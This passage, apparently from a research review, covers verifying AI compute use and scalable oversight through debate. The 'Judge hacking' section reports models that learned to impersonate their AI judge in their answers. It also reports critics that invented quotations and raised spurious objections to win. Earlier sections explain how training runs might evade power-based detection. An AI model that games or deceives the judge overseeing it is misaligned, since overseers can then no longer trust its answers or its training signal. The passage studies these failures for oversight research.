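For example, the country declares that a data centre has 10,000 chips and that 6,000 of them trained a particular model from 3 to 20 March. Each entry is a positive claim that a challenger can dispute and a trusted cluster can test. The inspector then adds up the chip time in the entries. If the time left over is too short for a forbidden run, no such run took place on those chips.

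A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If verified entries cover 90% of that, the remaining 8.76 million are well short of the 21.6 million needed for the training run in the earlier example. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same 10% gap leaves 87.6 million chip-hours, enough for four such runs. The inspector would have to account for more than 97.5% of the chip-hours to rule out even one. Ten 10,000-chip data centres with 10% gaps would leave the same total unaccounted for, and developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites.

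A dishonest country could also declare that a job took twice as long as it needed and use the spare time for something else. To detect this, the inspector must know how fast the job could have run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed as an unsolved research problem.

### Counting use from invoices

A simpler kind of accounting uses records that cloud companies already keep. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's use as

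operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips.

If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that rate for 90 days, they do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Twice a year, the companies would report the totals, with billing and usage records, to accredited auditors or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports.

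An auditor would need to know something about chips but could do much of this work without knowing how to train a model, and nobody would have to reveal data or weights. However, the totals show only how much computing a customer did, not what it was for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can split the computing among several providers or countries.

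### Looking for hidden chips

Even after accounting for every known chip, a verifier must still check the claim that there are no others. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Since the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, an inspector could in principle record each new chip and where it went. Chips already in use would have to be declared and counted, and cameras could show whether any left the building. Inspectors could start this work immediately if governments let them in, and counting chips takes far less expertise than examining a training run. But a country that had hidden chips before the counting began could leave them undeclared.

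Infrared images taken from outside can reveal an undeclared data centre, and its power use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training runs from power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, so their power use rises and falls fairly regularly. In simulations, the method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs when a meter took at least two readings a second, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

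The researchers also tried eight ways to hide the beat. Only one, which made extreme changes to the amount of work in each cycle, got past the detector. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, this method needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

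These are good results for a method that needs no access to data, weights or code, but nobody has yet shown that it works as well on a real data centre. The simulations compared training with inference (answering users' requests), but a climate model might also produce a regular pattern.

### What inspectors could use today

| Method | What the inspector must see | What the inspector must know | How far it has got |
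|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and invoices | Usage logs and bills | Bookkeeping and some knowledge of chips | The records exist, but the audits are a proposal |
| Counting chips | The inside of data centres | How to identify the chips and keep track of them | Ready to start if governments give access |
| Power metering | The site's electricity supply | How to set up the detector and interpret its alarms | Works in simulation |
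| Re-running on a trusted cluster | The cluster's chips and software, but not the secret data | Chip security, software and AI training | Re-running works in small experiments, but the trusted cluster is a proposal |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | The people who do the work | How to question witnesses, with some technical help | Has precedents in other fields |

Compute accounting for a whole country, also still a proposal, would combine several of these methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world as evidence for checking declared work, but it does not try to find undeclared clusters. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting how much data can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could still answer users' requests but could not efficiently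 join a large training run. An inspector would check the cables and switches without needing to see any code.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, warn that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until that research is done. These forecasts are not independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage each co-wrote two of the three reports.

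Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so a government with few experts could start with them. A large secret run involves many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

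## When does argument between experts help a judge who knows less than they do?

When a calculation cannot settle a dispute between experts, someone has to decide whom to believe. Suppose a developer's expert tells a parliamentary committee that an AI agent entered a government database by accident, and a critic's expert replies that it broke in deliberately. The committee members cannot read the logs themselves. Philosophers have studied what people in this position can reasonably rely on, while economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to structure the argument so that the judge needs less knowledge.

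### What a novice can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts and has no time to learn their subject. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the two experts give;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, including the bodies that award degrees and licences;
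- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A novice can't check much of what an expert says in an argument, and often can't tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But the novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide to expertise, because good coaching produces them too.

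Counting heads works only if the experts formed their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a ratio: how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. When experts X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio is

When two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H, their combined support for H is measured by [P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]. The first ratio is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

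Suppose two experts, X and Y, each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim has an even chance of being true, X's support multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the chance to 80%. If Y worked independently, Y's support multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises the chance to 94%. If Y simply repeats whatever X says, Y's support adds no evidence and the chance stays at 80%. Ten evaluators who all relied on the developer's own summary of its logs would count as little more than one.

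David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. He says that an opinion adopted from another expert can still add information if, for example, the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. This would help a committee only if it knew how the followers had chosen.

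Goldman regards degrees and licences as another form of agreement, because examiners award them to students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners themselves accept. If a whole field is mistaken, its credentials are poor evidence that an expert is right. A novice can often find out who pays an expert, which can help reveal bias. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But both experts may have something to gain, and a novice will struggle to notice a bias that everyone in the field shares.

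Track records may be the best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An AI researcher who keeps predicting correctly what new models will be able to do earns trust in the same way. However, a juror can rarely look up an expert's past predictions, and explanations of why an agent did something may never be tested this way. Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes have good reasons to trust one expert over another, but often don't.

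### How rivals bring out the facts

Goldman treats an expert's interest in the outcome as a reason for doubt. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether a decision-maker can use such interests. In their model, the parties can hide facts but can't fake them, because whatever they reveal comes with proof.

A shrewd decision-maker may need to hear from only one interested party. Suppose an insurer knows that a developer has measured its model's error rate and that the result lies somewhere between 0% and 10%. If the developer says nothing, the insurer might assume 5%. Any developer with a lower rate would then publish it, so the insurer would take silence to mean a rate between 5% and 10% and assume 7.5%. Developers with rates below 7.5% would now publish as well. This continues until every developer has a reason to publish except one with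 the worst possible result. The insurer doesn't need to know how to test a model, but it must know that the test took place and which results the developer would want to hide.

An unsophisticated judge takes each fact at face value and doesn't ask what is missing, so a single party can mislead the judge by showing only the favourable facts. Milgrom and Roberts find that adding a rival is "not generally sufficient" to prevent this. For instance, two developers that both want looser rules may hide the same facts.

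Competition works if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough. Suppose a victim is suing a developer, and a judge who knew everything would award $2 million. If the judge has seen only the developer's evidence and is about to award $1 million, the victim can reveal the rest and get $2 million. If the judge is about to award $3 million, the developer will reveal the missing evidence instead. Any wrong award is worse for one of them than the right one, and that party can correct it. The judge only has to understand the facts once they are revealed, and doesn't need to be suspicious of either party.

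Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, consider parties with a wider range of interests. Each party can add information but can't take away what the others have revealed, so in their model more competition never leaves the judge with strictly less information. But it can leave the judge with different information, which may be less useful for the decision. They also assume that gathering evidence takes no effort or money. When proving a fact takes a lot of either, each party may leave the job to others. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that an additional party can then make the judge worse off.

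### Why paid advocates may search harder

Someone has to find a fact before anyone can reveal it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a neutral investigator with two advocates who each look for evidence for one side.

In a simple version of their model, a regulator can tighten the rules for an AI model, relax them or leave them alone. Searching for evidence in favour of tightening the rules costs K and succeeds with probability x, and the same goes for a search for evidence in favour of relaxing them. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the rules stay as they are. The regulator can't see how hard anyone has searched, so it pays a reward of w only if the rules change.

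An investigator who makes both searches finds evidence on exactly one side with probability 2x(1 − x). After only one search, the probability is x. The second search therefore adds just x(1 − 2x) to the chance of a reward, because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first finding. It pays only if

w × x(1 − 2x) ≥ K.

If x is a half or more, no reward is large enough. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one of them.

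Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays each of them only if the rules change in that advocate's direction. If the other advocate is searching too, a search gives each a chance of x(1 − x) of being paid, so it pays when

w × x(1 − x) ≥ K.

Neither expert has to worry about undermining their own case, because finding the contrary evidence is the other's job. The table assumes that a search costs $5,000 and succeeds 30% of the time.

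| | One investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest reward that makes both searches worthwhile | $41,667 | $23,810 |
| Average total pay | $17,500 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the two searches | $10,000 | $10,000 |

This advantage disappears if the regulator can tell whether the investigator did the work, as researchers could in Gujarat by rechecking the pollution auditors' readings.

Advocates can also do worse than a neutral investigator. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, describes a legislature that will adopt a new policy only if two pieces of evidence both support it. A neutral investigator may look for both. If rival advocates each have to look for one, neither will look, because each knows that one piece is useless alone and that the opponent has no reason to supply the other. An inquiry into an AI incident could have this problem if it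 needed both the agent's logs and its training records to reach any finding.

### When one side holds all the evidence

A victim who strongly opposes the developer may still be unable to correct a mistaken judge, because the developer has the logs. Milgrom and Roberts's result for unsophisticated judges then does not apply, since it requires that whichever party would suffer from a mistake can prove the facts that would correct it. Gentzkow and Kamenica likewise assume that every party can carry out any investigation it likes. Offering an advocate a generous reward doesn't help if the advocate has no access to the records.

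A suspicious judge can still learn something from what a developer withholds, if the judge knows what records should exist. If a developer keeps a log for each day and hands over 28 of the 30 for June, the judge can assume the worst about the other two. If nobody outside the company knows how many logs exist, the judge can't tell that any are missing. Requiring developers to publish a hash of each day's log would at least reveal how many there were.

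Access to evidence is not enough if the judge can't understand it. In the economic models, the judge understands every fact as soon as a party proves it. Computer scientists have tried to do without this assumption by having the parties break a complicated dispute into pieces simple enough for the judge to understand.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes training AI systems to debate before a human judge. Two systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which was more truthful and useful, and developers train the systems by rewarding the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, because lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie. People could also debate each other under the same rules.

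Each side attacks the weakest step in the other's argument. The opponent must defend that step with further statements, the attacker picks the weakest of those, and so on until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle.

Suppose a developer says its agent tried to break into a website 40 times in June, and a critic says 52. The judge has no time to read a month of logs.

1. Each side gives a figure for every day. They agree on 37 attempts over 29 days, but for 12 June the developer says 3 and the critic says 15.
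2. Each side gives a figure for every hour of 12 June. They differ only between 2 and 3 p.m., when the developer says there were no attempts and the critic says there were 12.
3. The critic picks out one request from that hour, in which the agent asked the website for a page that had no public link.
4. The judge reads that request, hears both explanations and decides whether it was an attempted break-in.

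The debate narrows the dispute as bisection does, but at the last step this judge has to decide what counts as a break-in rather than redo a calculation as a referee would. The parties to a debate also choose how to divide up the question. A claimant could break a claim into smaller ones that are all true but don't establish it, so the challenger must be free to attack the reasoning as well as the facts.

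Irving and his co-authors proved that, in theory, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. The proof relies on repeatedly halving the computation, as bisection does, and 1,000 halvings reduce an impossibly long computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to a single step. But the honest debater has to know the correct state of the computation at each halfway point, so the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

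### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limits that a dishonest one can exploit. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, a debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion, with so many steps that neither side knows which one is wrong. The honest opponent may be certain that the argument contains an error but unable to point to it.

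Large prime numbers provide an example. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Computers can quickly test whether a 600-digit number is prime, but if it is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. Suppose a debater claims that such a product is prime because no number in the lower half of the range of possible divisors divides it, and no number in the upper half does either. One of these statements must be false. The honest opponent knows this from running the quick test, but does not know which statement to attack. Finding the divisor means halving the range about 1,000 times, and a wrong guess at any point leads the judge to a true statement.

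The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true claims need one. Accepting the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere wouldn't help either, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument.

Bisection avoids this problem because the honest party has carried out the whole computation and can compare its own numbers with the opponent's. In *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras bring debate closer to this. The two sides argue about a step-by-step procedure for answering the question. Some steps may require a small human judgment, such as whether a reply is rude. One side carries out the procedure and records each step, and the other can do the same and point to a mistake. The judge then needs to make only a few of the human judgments.

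"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater have a manageable amount of work, even when the opponent has far more computing power. In the prime-number example, trying every divisor would not be an acceptable procedure because nobody could finish it. An honest debater could run the quick test and defend every step, so that test would be acceptable.

This assumes that a suitable procedure exists and is short enough to carry out. It is hard to see what that procedure would be for a question such as why an agent opened a particular file. When people's answers to the small questions vary by chance, slight changes in how they tend to answer must also not affect the result too much.

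### Estimating how likely each step is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate that doesn't require finding the flaw in an argument. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. If the prover thinks an estimate is too high or too low, the debate can move to that smaller claim, which the prover divides in the same way. This continues until the judge can check a claim directly.

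The estimator can do well without knowing which claim is false, as long as the prover can't tell whether the estimates are too high or too low. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

The main assumption is that the argument is stable, which means that small errors in the estimated probability of each claim don't change the probability of the conclusion much. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 20 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance. If each has a 95% chance, that falls to 36%, so the argument is not stable. If the conclusion needs only any 11 of the 20 claims to be true, it is almost certain in both cases.

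The argument about divisors is extremely unstable. If the prover splits the range into a million parts, the estimator can reasonably say that each part has a 99.9999% chance of containing no divisor, but whether the number is prime depends on whether any part contains one. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. This requirement is easier to meet for claims that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, such as the claim that a company ran no secret training, than for claims that depend entirely on a long chain of uncertain inferences.

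### How much the judge has to read

A judge's time is often the scarcest resource in a dispute. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how many bits (ones and zeros) a judge must inspect, in both the debate transcript and the original evidence (the "input"), to reach the right verdict.

They represent a computation as a circuit of simple logical operations called gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts them all or gives the number of a gate that Alice got wrong. The judge reads this number, then Alice's result for that gate and the two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 0 and Alice has written that the AND gate gives 1, she loses. For a circuit with s gates, the judge has to read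 at most

log₂ s + 3 bits.

With a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, although Alice has to write down a billion results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination. Like bisection, it leads to one small check, but Bob goes straight to the error instead of narrowing the search in rounds.

Judging a debate is itself a computation, so the debaters can apply cross-examination to that too. This leads to the main theorem. For an input of n bits, the problems that a judge can settle in a debate by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains every PSPACE problem, plus those that can be solved in the same way with a limited amount of advice, fixed in advance for each input length. So if an efficient debate can settle a problem, it can do so with the judge reading very few bits.

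The researchers say that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is roughly the minimum for any question whose answer can depend on every bit of the input. For an input of n bits, the theorem's limit is a multiple of log n that depends on the problem. If the judge's original task took a circuit of n³ gates, the limit would be about 63 queries. That is still very few, but each query reads only one bit, which is much simpler than a human judgment about whether an agent was trying to break in.

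The theorem again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds Alice's mistake and obfuscated arguments can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

They also assume that the judge never misreads or misunderstands anything. One part of the paper allows a judge to be wrong up to a third of the time, but those errors come from choosing at random what to read. Such a judge must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, so choosing at random saves very little reading.

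Human judges make other kinds of mistakes, and a judge who reads so little has few chances to notice them. A judge who misread 1% of bits at random would have only a 72% chance of reading all 33 correctly. A dishonest debater who knows what a judge tends to misunderstand can also try to steer the argument toward it. We need experiments to find out how often real judges get the final point right.

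## How often do non-expert judges reach the right verdict?

Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they already know, and count how often judges pick the right answer after hearing the arguments. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Debate is therefore useful only if judges do better with it than they would by guessing, by working alone, or by hearing from a single adviser (consultancy).

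Before 2025, the results of debate experiments depended largely on what the judge could see, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found weak gains or none on problems where the judge saw everything. Some of the early success therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence it could not otherwise see. A committee that already has a developer's logs but can't interpret them would not get that benefit.

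### Ordinary people and scientific claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each question offered one true statement and one false one. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (true) or paid for research into them and then lost interest (false).

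Participants first chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate conditions, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each copy argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and participants could question it. Everyone then chose again.

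| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |
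| Majority vote of three people who had read a debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same vote, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the main debate condition, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, in which people heard from a single persuasive adviser, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so they were not right more often. Yet their average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

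Of the 92 people who judged after reading a debate, 53 (57.6%) were right, where guessing would give 46 on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so this result alone does not show that they do better than chance.

The people who read a debate also began ten points below those who questioned a consultant, and finished only nine points above them. With groups this small, the true difference at the end could be anywhere from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. Some of the debate readers' improvement might have happened without any useful argument, because people who start below 50% and guess again tend to move up towards 50%. This can't easily explain all of it, though. Of the 23 people who changed their minds, 19 moved to the true statement, whereas only 13 or 14 would have if they had changed at random.

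In three conditions, people judged the same question before and after a debate, and combining these conditions gives a steadier estimate. Among those 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after it, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 64% for the second figure. Debate therefore seems to help, but people are still wrong about four times in ten, which would deter many challengers from paying for an expensive check.

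Accuracy also depended on people's initial beliefs. Carro and colleagues had asked everyone a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people whose general belief was correct. Those with the false belief improved more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right.

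Judges' confidence after a debate was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. In a pool of debate judges who were right 61.3% of the time overall, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74.0% of the time. A tribunal could treat an unsure verdict as no verdict and ask for more evidence, but it would have to leave many disputes open. Only 27.6% of the judgments had a confidence of 85 or more, and 75.0% of those were right.

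The questions were simpler than most disputes about AI because each depended on a fact rather than a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements from sources such as NASA, and no subject experts checked them.

### Rhetorical tricks

A debater can also win by appealing to a judge's habits. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and choose between two suspects. AI models argued both sides from the same facts and could not invent evidence. The researchers made 68 debates from four stories. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four devices:

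- anchoring, which puts a favourable point early so that it colours what follows;
- verbosity, which adds length;
- jargon, which makes an argument sound expert without adding to it;
- fallacies, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.

The side accusing the real culprit used the device in half of the rewritten debates, and the side accusing an innocent suspect used it in the other half. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. At most 80 people judged each device, so the study can't show which devices work or whether one works better than another.

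Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for effect by testing each one on six AI models before showing it to people. They kept a rewritten debate only if the device made the argument more persuasive to at least one model and less persuasive to none. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Ordinary padding or jargon may therefore have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. However, a developer with a lot at stake could test its arguments on AI models in the same way before presenting them to a committee.

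About 30% of the people who read a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other readers chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the trick may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it, but they may also have already disbelieved that side and so been quicker to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, each story always used the same order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. If the two pairs had equal numbers of readers, judges were right about 52% of the time overall.

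Of the 242 people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest were right 46% of the time. Nobody has shown that telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate, but a tribunal could easily try it, for example by having its members list the evidence for each side before they vote.

### Why the critic must know more than the judge

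AI judges could hear far more disputes than people can, but debate has not reliably made them more accurate. Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to several AI models. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although chance could explain the fall. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, it fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it.

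Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the same model acts as critic and may dispute the solution or endorse it, much as a real challenger may decide not to challenge. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

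The researchers did not use plain accuracy because it flatters a judge who approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge scores 75% without catching a single error. They used a measure called macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two. For each kind, the score is

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false labels + missed cases).

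The judge who approves everything scores 0.86 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.43. The table shows how many points debate added over consultancy, and how often judges who were correct had worked through the problem themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
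| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the last two. Elasky and colleagues explain that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the criticism instead of just repeating it. In the last two pairings, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic.

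Where debate worked, it helped mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 points. A good critic could give the judge something definite to test, such as an input that made a program fail. The judges scored within three points of their critics, so a better critic would probably have helped more than a longer debate.

In the successful pairings, removing every speech after the first critique left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, judges who heard two independent consultants argue for the solution still did worse than judges who heard a debate. For an insurer or a small regulator, this suggests paying for one competent, independent review before paying for a long hearing. These results would be a poor guide to disputes in which nobody can point to the error at once, which are the disputes that debate is meant, in theory,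 to narrow down over many rounds.

The condition rests on only five pairings. The three successful ones were also the most capable, and both parts of the condition failed together in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Simplifying the judge's instructions also reduced the gain in the first pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3.

### Judge hacking

These experiments tested judges on debaters who had not practised against them. But a developer can train a model by having another model judge its answers and rewarding those that the judge accepts. After thousands of attempts, the model may learn what that judge accepts rather than what is true, which researchers call judge hacking. A company that argues before the same tribunal year after year could similarly learn what that tribunal accepts.

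Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) under three of the judges.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
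| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the 12 combinations of model and judge improved the model's average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. The judges sometimes accepted very simple mistakes. In one solution, the larger model worked out every number correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it.

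In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more answers while accuracy fell. The researchers report that adding a critic can prevent much of this.

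In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. That accuracy stayed near its peak may matter more than the two-point improvement, because on a question with no answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training before the decline began.

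The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early trials its objections grew longer, and it won almost every case whether or not the solution was right. Limiting its objections to 150 words or fewer stopped this, but left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. They add that critics in Wells and colleagues (2026) similarly learned to win by raising spurious objections.

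When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their judges were stronger and their critics had not been trained to win. Rebuttals therefore seem most useful when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to make false claims.

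Researchers disagree about which judges are most at risk of being fooled. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang's results suggest that the risk depends on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge that was better in absolute terms. With 12 combinations of small models, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Nearly all of those judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than their models. Either way, people choosing a judge can test it beforehand on plausible wrong answers, which takes little effort.

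### Letting the experts reach agreement

Debate rewards experts for holding their positions, whereas *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested asking them to settle the question together. Two AI models that have given different answers read each other's arguments, identify the crux of their disagreement, and decide whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other. After up to five turns, a weaker model gives the final answer.

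The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts had originally disagreed and exactly one had been right. Averaged over 12 combinations of experts, judges and question sets, the judges scored:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate presentations by both experts | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Better expert in each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

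Debate did about as well as choosing at random between the two experts' answers. Collaboration did better, but mostly because the experts effectively made the decision instead of the judge. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the one judge whose behaviour the paper reports adopted their agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Someone who knew which expert was usually better could have done better still by always choosing that expert's answer, which supports Goldman's view that track records may be a novice's best evidence.

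The benefit over debate also varied a lot, from 21.3 points with one pair of experts to 4.3 with the other. For the second pair, more capable judges did about three points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts follow instructions and reason honestly, which would be a risky assumption about a developer defending its own conduct. Two independent evaluators who had measured different error rates for the same model would be better candidates, since neither has much reason to mislead the other. They could still agree on a wrong answer, and Jiang and colleagues warn that people may then rely on it too much.

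### What a panel adds

A panel can be more accurate than its members if their mistakes are independent. If n judges vote, n is odd, and each is right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

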